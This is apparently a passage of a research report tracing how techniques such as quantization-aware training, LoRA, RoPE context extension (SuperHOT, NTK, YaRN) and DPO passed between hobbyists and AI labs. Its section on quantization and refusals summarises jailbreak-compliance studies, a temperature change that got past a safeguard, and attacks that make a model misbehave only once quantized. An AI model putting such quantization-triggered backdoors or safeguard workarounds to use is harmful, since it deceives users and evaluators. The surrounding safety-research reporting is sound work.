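People who quantize a finished model accept whatever loss of quality the rounding causes. The developer can instead use quantization-aware training, which applies the final format's rounding during training so that the model learns weights that still work well when rounded.

Google applied quantization-aware training to Gemma 3 in April 2025. The team trained the model for about 5,000 further steps, using the unrounded model's probabilities as targets (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025, *Gemma 3 QAT Models*). This is distillation in Hinton's original sense, with the model as its own teacher. The largest version, with 27 billion weights, shrank from 54 GB to 14.1 GB, small enough to fit on a gaming graphics card.

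The hobbyists' influence on this release is unusually easy to see. Google trained for Q4_0 and found, using llama.cpp's perplexity test, that the extra training removed 54% of the increase in perplexity caused by rounding. Google's *gemma 3 qat* collection on Hugging Face offers GGUF files labelled for llama.cpp and Ollama, a program for running models at home. Yvinec and Culliton point readers to alternative versions by Unsloth, the llama.cpp group and Bartowski, a prolific uploader of quantized models. There is less evidence that quality held up. The Decoder noted at the time that Google had published no updated benchmark results.

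Google repeated the exercise in 2026, and its *Gemma 4 QAT models* called Q4_0 "popular". The files came out on 5 June, according to *Gemma 4 QAT vs non-QAT* (3h4x, 2026). 3h4x, a blogger, had both an official copy and an ordinary quantized one and wanted to know whether the label was more than marketing.

But no one has documented a hobbyist contribution to the training method itself. Willison (2025) had not heard of it before the Gemma 3 release, and found that TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main toolkits for building neural networks, already supported it. Labs also have their own strong reason to use fewer bits. A computer has to read the model's active weights from memory to write each token, and smaller weights make this faster and cheaper for labs as well as hobbyists. For Gemma 4, Google designed a second format around the chips in phones, which has no obvious precedent on the hobbyist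 forums. It shrinks the smallest model to about 1 GB, with some parts stored at 2 bits.

Hardware explains even more of OpenAI's choice. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes post-training the models with most of their weights in MXFP4, a format in which each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. This lets the larger model fit on one 80 GB data-centre GPU and the smaller one in 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. MXFP4 belongs to a 2023 industry standard whose backers include Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI says it developed the models "with feedback from the open-source community", and Xuan-Son Nguyen's work on them shows that it wanted them to run in llama.cpp, but neither fact suggests that the number format came from hobbyists.

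In October 2024, Meta released quantized versions of its smallest Llama 3.2 models for use on phones. It made some of them by combining quantization-aware training with LoRA adapters. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, has about a trillion 4-bit weights. They take up some 500 GB, so Moonshot probably chose 4-bit weights to reduce the cost of running the model in data centres.

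Labs would therefore very likely have moved to low precision without llama.cpp. Hobbyists gave Google a target format, a test and a ready audience. This is close to the pattern von Hippel's theory predicts, in which users show that they want a function (running models on a machine they already own) and the manufacturer engineers a better version of it.

### When an adapter is enough

For years it was unclear how much performance people lost by training adapters instead of the whole model. *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, gave the most detailed answer so far. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman wrote it with colleagues at Thinking Machines, a company founded by former OpenAI staff. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate, or step size, for each setting. Badly chosen learning rates had made many earlier comparisons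 hard to interpret.

In the new experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning under two conditions. The first is that the adapter covers all the layers, especially the large blocks between the attention layers, which hold most of the weights. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, and many people followed their example, but Dettmers and colleagues reported in 2023 that this wasn't enough. In the new experiments, attention-only adapters did worse than other adapters of nearly equal size, which rules out the simplest explanation, that they have fewer parameters to train.

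The other condition is that the adapter is large enough to store the information in the training data. Earlier research had estimated that a network can store about two bits per weight, and a typical training text carries at most about one bit per token that the model could memorise. By that rough estimate, 100 million tokens would need up to 50 million trained weights. Adapters that were too small still learned, but more slowly. Large batches (many examples per training step) also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the adapter's rank.

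Reinforcement learning needs much less adapter capacity than supervised fine-tuning. "LoRA Without Regret" tested a type in which the model writes a whole solution and learns only whether it was right, which gives about one bit of information per attempt. One run used 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so it provided at most 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama has 3 million parameters, and rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The paper predicts that an adapter could also reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained on 5.3 million attempts, but it does not test this.

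Adapters save computing time as well. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token: N² each to run the layer, pass the gradient back and compute the weight update. LoRA replaces the N² for the weight update with small operations that total 6Nr. With N at 4,096 and r at 16, LoRA needs about 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines had a commercial interest in LoRA, since days after the post it launched Tinker, a paid service for training LoRA adapters. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, remarked that the post had "telegraphed" the product and given LoRA legitimacy. The experiments are easy to repeat, though, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* guide shows users of its training library how. Schulman's team also drew on open tools. It used the default settings of Hugging Face's PEFT and could not improve on them, discussed Unsloth's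 advice on settings, and thanked Weizhu Chen, one of LoRA's inventors, and Daniel Han, presumably the co-founder of Unsloth. By 2025, a method from Microsoft had passed through open tools to another company and back into open tools, with a citation or an acknowledgement at nearly every step.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce models that score equally well but differ in other ways. Schulman's team mostly measured accuracy in mathematics and how well the models predicted text similar to their training data. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights instead and found that the two methods leave changes with very different structure. This could matter for subliminal learning, since Nief and colleagues saw a hidden preference pass to student models trained with small adapters but not to fully fine-tuned ones. The difference hardly matters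 to someone who wants a model to follow a format or solve equations, but someone who wants to know what else the model picked up has to test for it.

### Whether quantization changes refusals

Most people who run a model at home use a 4-bit copy, while the developer has usually tested the 16-bit original. Until 2025, hobbyists mainly asked whether the copy was still capable. Researchers have since asked whether it still refuses the same requests as the original, and their findings conflict.

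*Q-resafe* (Chen et al., 2025) reported that quantization weakens safety training and proposed a repair. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii et al., 2025) compared four quantization methods on Llama and Mistral models and found no single best method at 4 bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized versions of six models with up to 7 billion weights. In nine of those versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points even though the usual quality scores held steady or rose.

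Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods from academic research that run sample text through the model to decide how to round its weights. The hobbyists' Q4_K_M format never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points. Other AI models judged the answers, but two judges agreed on about 90% of them, and drops of 60 points are too large to be a judging error.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers the best explanation of why such audits disagree. Kaya gave Llama 3.2 3B 400 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in a story or some other disguise. The original complied with 45.0% of them and an ordinary 4-bit copy with 34.8%. Other copies of the same model gave other results:

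| Format | Bits per weight | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | −1.3 |
| Ordinary 4-bit | 4.50 | −10.3 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | −5.2 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +1.0 |
| llama.cpp's Q4_K_M | 5.00 | +2.5 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −16.0 |

The changes for 8-bit, AWQ and Q4_K_M are small enough to be chance. The ordinary 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A Qwen model changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya started the model's reply with a few compliant words, the 4-bit copy continued into harmful content more often than the original, by 6 points according to an AI judge and 19 according to Kaya's own labels. A newer Qwen model showed no clear change.

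Kaya then tested whether any errors of that size would have had the same effect. Rounding leaves a small error in every weight. Shuffling those errors, or replacing them with random noise of equal size, produced changes in both directions that averaged near zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the estimated effect, and doubling the errors made it larger. The direction of the change therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, and two 4-bit copies of one model can differ from each other as much as from the original. This would explain why Kadadekar found that AWQ cut refusals by 23 points in Llama 3.2 3B while Kaya's AWQ copy hardly changed, although the two also used different prompts and software. The experiment covered only three small models, and Kaya was the only human judge.

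These effects are also hard to measure. Even Kaya's 8-bit copies, which made no overall difference, changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of individual prompts, so a few striking before-and-after examples prove very little. In one case from *Q-resafe*, lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, from 0.9 to 0.7 got past a safeguard. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, checked a common way of counting refusals, which is to search for phrases such as "I can't". The search found only a third of the refusals that human readers found in their sample, partly because one family of models typed a curly apostrophe where the list had a straight one. Measured with a better detector, refusals fell by 4.7 points on average under NF4 across eight models of under 2 billion weights. Harmful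 compliance rose by 2.6 points after correction against human labels.

The same study found no general pattern in behaviour other than refusal. NF4 made three of the eight models better at telling true answers from invented ones and three worse. One model gained 10 points or lost 14, depending on how the researchers posed the multiple-choice questions.

A 4-bit copy made in good faith probably behaves much like the original in most cases, with occasional large exceptions that quality scores don't reveal. But Egashira and colleagues, whose work Kaya cites, showed in 2024 and 2025 that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once somebody quantizes it. One of their attacks targeted GGUF.

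None of these audits covered models that a lab had trained for low precision. A lab that trains a model this way can at least run its safety tests on the same weights that people will download. With other models, whoever makes the 4-bit copy chooses how to round the weights, often with a single command and without checking which requests the copy refuses.

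## Longer context windows: from a forum post to OpenAI's open models

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Extending it is not an alignment method, but this report covers it because hobbyists and labs left a better record of it than of any other technique they share, with dated forum posts, published formulas and citations in both directions. In a little over two years, the idea went from an adapter for erotic fiction to OpenAI's open-weight models. The detailed record makes it a useful standard for judging techniques that are less well documented.

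### How a model keeps track of position

The original LLaMA could handle 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, which a role-play session soon uses up. The limit comes from the way the model represents word order.

In each attention layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a query and a key. The more closely a token's query matches another token's key, the more the second token influences the first. This comparison ignores word order unless the model adds information about position. LLaMA adds this information with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021.

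RoPE groups the numbers into pairs and treats each pair as the hand of a clock. For a token at position m, it turns hand i by an angle of m × θᵢ, where

θᵢ = b^(−2i/d)

Here d is the length of the list, which is 128 in LLaMA, and b is a constant called the base, normally 10,000. The 64 hands therefore turn at different speeds. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, so the result depends on how far apart the tokens are.

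The fastest hand turns 57 degrees per token and completes a circle about every six tokens, so it is good for telling neighbouring words apart. The slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle. In a 2,048-token training text it turns less than 14 degrees, so a longer text turns it to angles that did not occur in training.

Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* that LLaMA's performance collapsed when they gave it twice its usual length of text, with perplexity rising from about 7 to more than 1,000. They showed that this can happen because an attention score that stays between −1 and 1 at every distance up to 2,048 tokens can exceed 8,000 at longer distances. Ordinary fine-tuning on longer texts hardly helped, extending the usable window to only 2,560 tokens after 10,000 training steps.

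### SuperHOT and Meta's paper

The first fix, position interpolation, divides every position by a factor s. With s = 4, position 6,000 becomes 1,500 and position 6,001 becomes 1,500.25. Fractional positions work because a clock hand can turn by a fraction of a step. A text of 8,192 tokens then stays within the range of angles the model was trained on.

A hobbyist called kaiokendev worked this out while making SuperHOT, a LoRA adapter for sexual fiction. The model card *SuperHOT Prototype 2 w/ 4-8K Context* explains that the base model may have overfitted to the positions it saw in training, so staying within those positions is easier than teaching it new ones. kaiokendev credits this diagnosis to Ofir Press, a researcher who had worked on the same problem, and lists several other approaches that failed, including an attempt to reproduce a method of Jianlin Su's.

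The fix takes two code changes, one that raises the maximum length to 8,192 tokens and one that multiplies the rotation speeds in the position encoding by 0.25. According to *SuperHOT Prototype 2 w/ 8K Context*, the model card for the smaller version, kaiokendev then trained a rank-4 adapter on a 4-bit base model with 1,200 samples, of which only about 400 were longer than 2,048 tokens. In informal testing, the larger version worked up to about 6,000 tokens, and kaiokendev assumed it would reach 8,000.

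Chen and colleagues at Meta published the same formula in June 2023 with far more evidence. They extended LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion weights, some of them to 32,768 tokens, using 1,000 training steps and up to 128 data-centre GPUs. On a collection of books, the smallest model's perplexity fell from 7.20 at its original length to 6.77 at 32,768 tokens, so it was making some use of the extra text. They also proved a bound on how much an interpolated attention score can differ from the values at trained positions, which is about 600 times tighter than the bound for untrained positions.

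Chen and colleagues add that they learned of SuperHOT "right before our release", and they link to a Reddit thread and a llama.cpp discussion about it. If Meta's account of the timing is right, the idea arose independently at Meta and in the hobbyist community. The account is plausible, because a team is unlikely to have planned, run and written up experiments on four model sizes in response to a new blog post.

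### Why the fast hands need protecting

A Reddit user called bloc97 read about both and noticed a flaw. Dividing every position by 4 slows all the hands equally. On the fastest hand, neighbouring words that used to be 57 degrees apart are now only 14 degrees apart, or less than 4 with s = 16. The model learned word order from the larger gaps, so it starts to confuse the order of nearby words.

The argument came from neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. Earlier NTK work had shown that networks struggle to learn fine detail from a simple input, such as a single position number, unless its encoding includes high frequencies. Position interpolation removes the highest of these frequencies.

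bloc97's post on r/LocalLLaMA, *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*, proposed changing the base instead:

b′ = b × s^(d/(d−2))

For LLaMA with s = 4, this raises the base from 10,000 to about 40,900. The fastest hand keeps its speed because its exponent is zero, and any base to the power of zero is 1. The slowest hand slows by a factor of exactly s, as in position interpolation, and the others slow by factors between 1 and s.

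The change took three lines of code, and bloc97 had derived the formula "during lunch". In a test on 40 long prompts, it extended LLaMA's window without fine-tuning and with much less damage than SuperHOT's scaling. bloc97 had neither the time nor the hardware to test it with fine-tuning. In the post, bloc97 thanks the people behind SuperHOT and discusses Meta's paper, so the post documents a transfer from both a hobbyist and a lab to another hobbyist.

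### From forum posts to YaRN

Another r/LocalLLaMA user, emozilla, dealt with a different problem. A fixed stretch also distorts short texts that never needed it, and the model still breaks down abruptly when a text passes the new limit. emozilla's version, "dynamic NTK", recalculates s as the text grows:

s = max(1, current length / trained length)

A 1,000-token conversation runs on the original settings, and one of 4,096 tokens gets s = 2. Programs usually save the keys of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. They must now save the keys before rotation, because every angle changes with s.

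bloc97 then corrected the NTK-aware method itself. Changing the base leaves some of the slower hands slightly too fast, so they still reach unfamiliar angles. The correction, "NTK-by-parts", first appeared as a proposed change to code on GitHub. It counts how many full turns each hand makes within the trained length. For LLaMA models, a hand that makes more than 32 turns keeps its speed, one that makes less than a single turn slows by the full factor s, and the rest get a mixture. By this rule, 17 of the original LLaMA's 64 hands stay as they were, 23 slow down fully and 24 fall in between.

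The hands are split this way because a fast hand passes through every angle many times during training, so a longer text adds no new angles. A hand that never completes a turn during training has a different angle at each position, which the model can use to tell where a token is in the text. A longer text moves that hand to angles the model has not seen.

The final version, YaRN ("Yet another RoPE extensioN method"), combines NTK-by-parts with a small adjustment to attention. It multiplies the attention scores by 1/t, where

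√(1/t) = 0.1 × ln(s) + 1

At s = 16, the scores grow by a factor of about 1.63, which concentrates attention on the best matches. The formula comes from fitting experiments on LLaMA, not from theory. The scaling adds no computation at run time, because a program can build it into the rotation tables it prepares in advance.

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues published the method in *YaRN* (2023) at the end of August, less than three months after Meta's paper. Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle gave Nous Research as their affiliation, and their contact addresses begin with "bloc" and "emozilla". The other authors were Honglu Fan, of EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group) and the University of Geneva, and Enrico Shippole. kaiokendev isn't an author, although kaiokendev's Hugging Face page lists a discussion titled "Work on a paper" that emozilla opened. The paper cites all three forum users by their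 handles.

(Readers who check the mathematics should know that one formula in the paper multiplies positions by s. Its appendix and a later blog post by EleutherAI give the correct version, which divides.)

Peng and Quesnelle's team compared the four methods on LLaMA 7B, whose perplexity on the test documents was 4.05 at its original length. Lower numbers are better:

| Method | 4,096 tokens, s = 4, no fine-tuning | 8,192 tokens, s = 4, no fine-tuning | 32,768 tokens, s = 16, 400 training steps |
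|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 6.39 | 6.18 | 3.57 |
| NTK-aware | 3.84 | over 10 | 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | 4.03 | 4.11 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 3.77 | 3.65 | 2.77 |

With s = 4, the NTK-aware method should reach 8,192 tokens, but it works well at 4,096 and fails at 8,192. Users therefore had to set s higher than the factor by which they wanted to extend the context. bloc97's original post had already used a setting of 8 to match SuperHOT's 4. NTK-by-parts mostly fixes this problem. The attention adjustment makes a large difference without fine-tuning but very little after it.

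Peng and colleagues claim that YaRN needs 10 times fewer tokens and 2.5 times fewer training steps than earlier methods. Their experiment doubling the window of Llama 2 7B to 8,192 tokens directly supports the second figure. YaRN reached a perplexity of 3.35 in 400 steps, and position interpolation reached 3.34 in 1,000. But YaRN also used only 2.5 times fewer tokens in that experiment, so the tenfold figure must be based on comparisons with other training runs.

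The training took little enough compute for a small group to do it. Extending Llama 2 7B to 64,000 tokens took 256 GPU-hours, and extending it further to 128,000 tokens took another 128 GPU-hours. The paper's claim of "no downsides" is too strong, because the 13-billion-parameter model with the longest window scored 51.9% on MMLU, down from 55.8%.

### Who adopted it

Software for running models at home adopted each step quickly. llama.cpp gained two settings, one for scaling positions and one for the base, and the programmer who proposed them cited kaiokendev, Meta and bloc97. cebtenzzre (2023) was already adding NTK-by-parts on GitHub, in *llama: implement YaRN RoPE scaling*, when the YaRN paper came out, and renamed the project a few days later. bloc97 took part in the discussion.

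Peng and his co-authors name two early adopters among larger developers. One is Alibaba, which they say used dynamic NTK in Qwen 7B, and they cite Qwen's own technical memo. Dynamic NTK first appeared in emozilla's Reddit post, so it probably passed from a hobbyist to a frontier lab within weeks.

The other is Code Llama, a family of programming models that Meta released in August 2023. It's a harder case, because Meta gives a different account. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) says that Meta started from its own position interpolation but changed the base instead, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and trained on sequences of 16,384 tokens. It says in a footnote that bloc97 had proposed raising the base "concurrently to our work". *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), by a second Meta team, calls the method "adjusted base frequency"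 (ABF) and also describes r/LocalLLaMA's version as concurrent. The two papers aren't independent sources, since Wenhan Xiong and Jingyu Liu worked on both.

Nobody disputes that NTK-aware interpolation and Meta's ABF are the same method. Peng and colleagues write in a conference poster that NTK-aware interpolation is "also known as ABF". It is unclear whether Meta got the method from Reddit.

The numbers suggest that Meta didn't borrow from bloc97, or at least didn't copy the formula. Code Llama's training sequences were four times as long as Llama 2's, and for that increase bloc97's rule gives a base of about 41,000. Meta used a base of one million, which the YaRN team calculated was equivalent to stretching the context by a factor of 88.6.

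Meta's researchers also reached the change by a different argument. Xiong and colleagues asked Llama 2 to repeat the first sentence of a long text and found that it couldn't attend beyond 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, even after much more training on long sequences. They blamed RoPE for weakening attention between distant tokens and raised the base to 500,000 to reduce the effect, whereas bloc97 had been worried about neighbouring tokens. In Meta's tests, the model with the new base was the only variant that could still repeat the first sentence at the full 32,768 tokens, although its perplexity was barely better than position interpolation's (6.323 against 6.341 on books).

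However, people at Meta knew about r/LocalLLaMA by June, when Chen's team linked to it, and bloc97's post appeared weeks before Code Llama. A researcher could have seen the idea there and tested larger values. The footnote doesn't give the date the team first saw the post. It seems more likely that the idea arose independently at Meta, but the evidence would also fit Meta borrowing the idea and choosing the number itself.

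OpenAI's case is much clearer, because its August 2025 model card for gpt-oss says that the company extended the context to 131,072 tokens "using YaRN" and cites the paper. YaRN's first two authors had developed the method in public on Reddit and GitHub. In gpt-oss, the extension applies to only half the attention layers, because the others are limited to 128 neighbouring tokens at a time.

Other developers use YaRN and related methods. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Microsoft's Phi-4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B as models with a raised base. For Qwen3, Alibaba raised the base to reach 32,000 tokens and then used YaRN with another technique to reach 128,000.

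Academic researchers have used emozilla's rule as a starting point and tested it. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) cites the Reddit post as "emozilla (2023)" and finds that a base of 8 million works better than the 4 million the rule suggested for training at 64,000 tokens. In 2026, the rule was still a default in research on models that also process images. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) uses it to raise the base from 1 million to 4 million and finds that a moderate increase like this is enough.

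### Why the record is so good

Reddit and GitHub date each post, so we can establish the order of events without relying on anyone's memory. Unlike a habit picked up from training data, a base of 1,000,000 is also recorded as a single number in a model's settings, where anyone who downloads the model can look it up.

The gain was also easy to measure. bloc97 could post a perplexity graph with the code, and a stranger could check it on a home computer the same day, so people at a lab didn't need to trust an anonymous user or share that user's taste in fiction. Hobbyists and labs have no comparable test that both would accept for a change in a model's manners or values.

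The paper gave labs a conventional source to cite. Before it was published, Meta had to credit a Reddit username in a footnote. OpenAI's model card cites only the paper, so readers have to follow the paper's references to find kaiokendev. If the forum users had never written a paper, OpenAI might have used the same formula without a citation, and the link would be much harder to prove.

The case also fits von Hippel's theory of lead users fairly well. Hobbyists needed long role-play on models they could run themselves, found a way to get it that took little compute, and shared the method freely. But they weren't the first to have long context windows. By August 2023, as Rozière and colleagues noted, OpenAI offered a version of GPT-4 with 32,000 tokens and Anthropic offered Claude with 100,000. Someone asked on kaiokendev's Hugging Face page whether Claude and ChatGPT might use similar techniques,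 but public evidence doesn't settle the question.

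## Direct preference optimization and its variants

Preference training changes how a model behaves, but hobbyists mostly went without it in early 2023. They could train models to copy a lab model's answers, but RLHF needed too much memory for most home computers. In May 2023 a Stanford team introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which requires neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It soon became the usual way for small teams to train on preference data, and Meta and Nvidia used it on very large models. Unlike the context-extension method YaRN, DPO seems to have become practical mainly through the work of salaried people.

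### How DPO removes the reward model

RLHF looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus β times its divergence from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept this goal but solved it on paper. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some prompt, and r(y) for that answer's reward. The best possible model is then

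π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and then rescales. With β at 0.1, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's gains a factor of about 2.7 over it. To see why this is the best model, rearrange the RLHF goal. It equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the trained model and π*, and a divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise.

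Earlier researchers knew this formula but had trouble using it, because Z is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. The Stanford team turned the formula round to get the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

Only the gap between two rewards matters for predicting a preference, and Z, which is the same for every answer to a given prompt, cancels out of that gap. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Training a model π to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible therefore means lowering

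loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

At the start of training, π and π₀ are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, and the rejected one about a third as likely. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. This margin corresponds to a predicted 57% chance that a person would prefer the chosen answer, and the loss falls to 0.554.

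Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without this weighting, its summaries of Reddit posts turned into the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

A subtler problem is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 also differ by 3, so they give the same loss of 0.554, even though the chosen answer has become less likely than before training. Lambert explains in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this often happens in practice. The lost probability has to go to other answers, including ones nobody rated, and the practical effect of this shift is still unclear.

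DPO appeals to people with one graphics card mainly because it doesn't require training a reward model or having the model write answers during training. The starting model never changes, so a program can compute its probabilities for the whole dataset in advance, which cuts peak memory by about half. A LoRA adapter makes these probabilities even easier to get, because switching the adapter off restores the starting model.

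### From the Stanford paper to Zephyr

Few people got good results with DPO at first. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper came out, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most models described as aligned had only had supervised fine-tuning. He says it took until about autumn to find the right data and settings for DPO.

Zephyr, a model that a Hugging Face team released in October 2023, changed this. The team started from Mistral 7B and trained it in two stages (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023). They first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5, filtered from the UltraChat dataset. When trained on the unfiltered data, the model had tended to begin answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car.

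For the DPO stage, the Zephyr team used UltraFeedback, a dataset that a group led from Tsinghua University in Beijing had just published. It contains 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models. GPT-4 scored the answers for qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The Zephyr team took the answer with the highest average score as the chosen answer and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They set β to 0.1 and the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁷. A run took two to four hours on 16 data-centre GPUs.

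On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. That was above the 6.86 of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which had ten times as many weights and a large budget for human feedback, but below GPT-3.5's 7.94. Zephyr was much weaker at mathematics and coding. The model failed badly when the team skipped the supervised stage and applied DPO directly to the base model, so DPO replaced only the last part of the usual process.

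These scores call for some caution because GPT-4 both rated the training data and graded the test. UltraFeedback also includes some questions from TruthfulQA, another benchmark on which Zephyr did well. The team had considered only helpfulness, not safety. Zephyr stood out from comparable models on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, according to *RLHF progress*, the issue of Nathan Lambert's Interconnects newsletter on the release of Tülu 2. Lambert connects this with the removal of refusals and similar phrases from the training data. That filtering was meant to fix an annoying habit, but it may also have made the model less cautious.

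Tülu 2 came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. The team used Zephyr's DPO settings to train a model with 70 billion weights. It worked on the first attempt, which Lambert said had never happened in his career. The transfer is well documented because the numbers match, a participant describes the copying, and Lambert is also an author of the Zephyr paper. Hugging Face used TRL, its own open-source training library, while Ai2 used a separate implementation of DPO.

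### Who supplied the missing knowledge

Lambert gives much of the credit to the low learning rate. Many practitioners start from about 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 600 times Zephyr's value, and a beginner who used that rate with DPO would probably have ruined the model. But a similarly low rate had been published before the autumn, at least if the current version of the Stanford paper matches the first. Its appendix gives a default of 1 × 10⁻⁶, only twice Zephyr's rate, and the same β as Zephyr.

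Data and base models probably explain more of the delay. Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback appeared only weeks before Zephyr, and Lambert also suspected that something about UltraFeedback suited DPO. If this explanation is right, DPO had lacked a dataset that came from a university group and a base model that came from a start-up, and a team of paid open-source developers combined them.

It's harder to say what hobbyists contributed. Some community members labelled Zephyr as overfitted in their own evaluation tables, which Lambert called premature but not unreasonable. One of the DPO authors explained on GitHub why the "rewards" that training programs report can fall even when training is going well. People outside the main teams were therefore testing the models, and there was public discussion of how to make the method work, but none of this shows that a hobbyist found the right learning rate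 or dataset. Somebody may have done so on a Discord server during the summer, but the documented credit so far belongs to the paid teams.

Hobbyists benefited afterwards because the Zephyr team published its data, code and settings, and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* lets TRL users apply the method without writing the loss. But the recipe may have worked less well on home hardware. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the Tülu 2 paper, compared full fine-tuning with QLoRA at the supervised stage. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, the fully fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model won 73.9% of the time and the QLoRA version 56.1%. For the 13-billion-weight model, the figures were 78.9% and 65.6%. The Tülu 2 team used the settings suggested in the QLoRA paper and didn't publish a comparison at the DPO stage.

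Larger companies followed in 2024. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 Instruct, and Nvidia used it for the 340-billion-weight Nemotron 4. Meta reported that it also tried PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and found that DPO needed less computing power and did better on instruction-following tests. There is less evidence about closed models. At the time of Tülu 2, Lambert hadn't heard of any commercial API model trained with DPO, and knew of at least one company that had tried it and given up. In December 2024, OpenAI began offering DPO to customers who fine-tune its models, but that doesn't show that it trains its own models this way.

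### IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

DPO fits in a few lines of code, so it is easy to modify, and researchers published dozens of variants. Four became well known among people who train open models.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Google DeepMind, addresses overconfidence in DPO. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, so training can keep widening the gap for a pair that only one person has judged once. IPO instead penalises the squared distance between the gap and a target of 1/(2β). With β at 0.1, the target is 5, so IPO would widen the gap of 3 in the example above but narrow a gap of 7.

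Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford and the start-up Contextual AI designed Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) to learn from single answers marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Such data are much easier to get, since many chat services have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and few users will read two answers to every question. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses inspired the formula.

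Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), from the Korean university KAIST, combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage. It trains the model to reproduce the chosen answer and adds a term that favours giving the chosen answer higher odds than the rejected one. An answer's odds are the probability that the model produces it divided by the probability that it doesn't. ORPO saves memory because it doesn't need a copy of the starting model for comparison. Hugging Face, KAIST and the data company Argilla used ORPO to train a large Zephyr model in April 2024.

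Simple preference optimization (SimPO), developed by researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton, also drops the starting model. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer, so a long answer can produce a large difference simply because of its length. SimPO instead averages them per token, and its loss requires the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by a fixed margin. The researchers released a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained with SimPO, and the model became popular among people who run models at home.

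Few large releases used any of these variants in full. Lambert argues that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, and the comparisons he cites include "The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur". The memory that ORPO and SimPO save is also much more useful to a hobbyist than to a company with thousands of GPUs.

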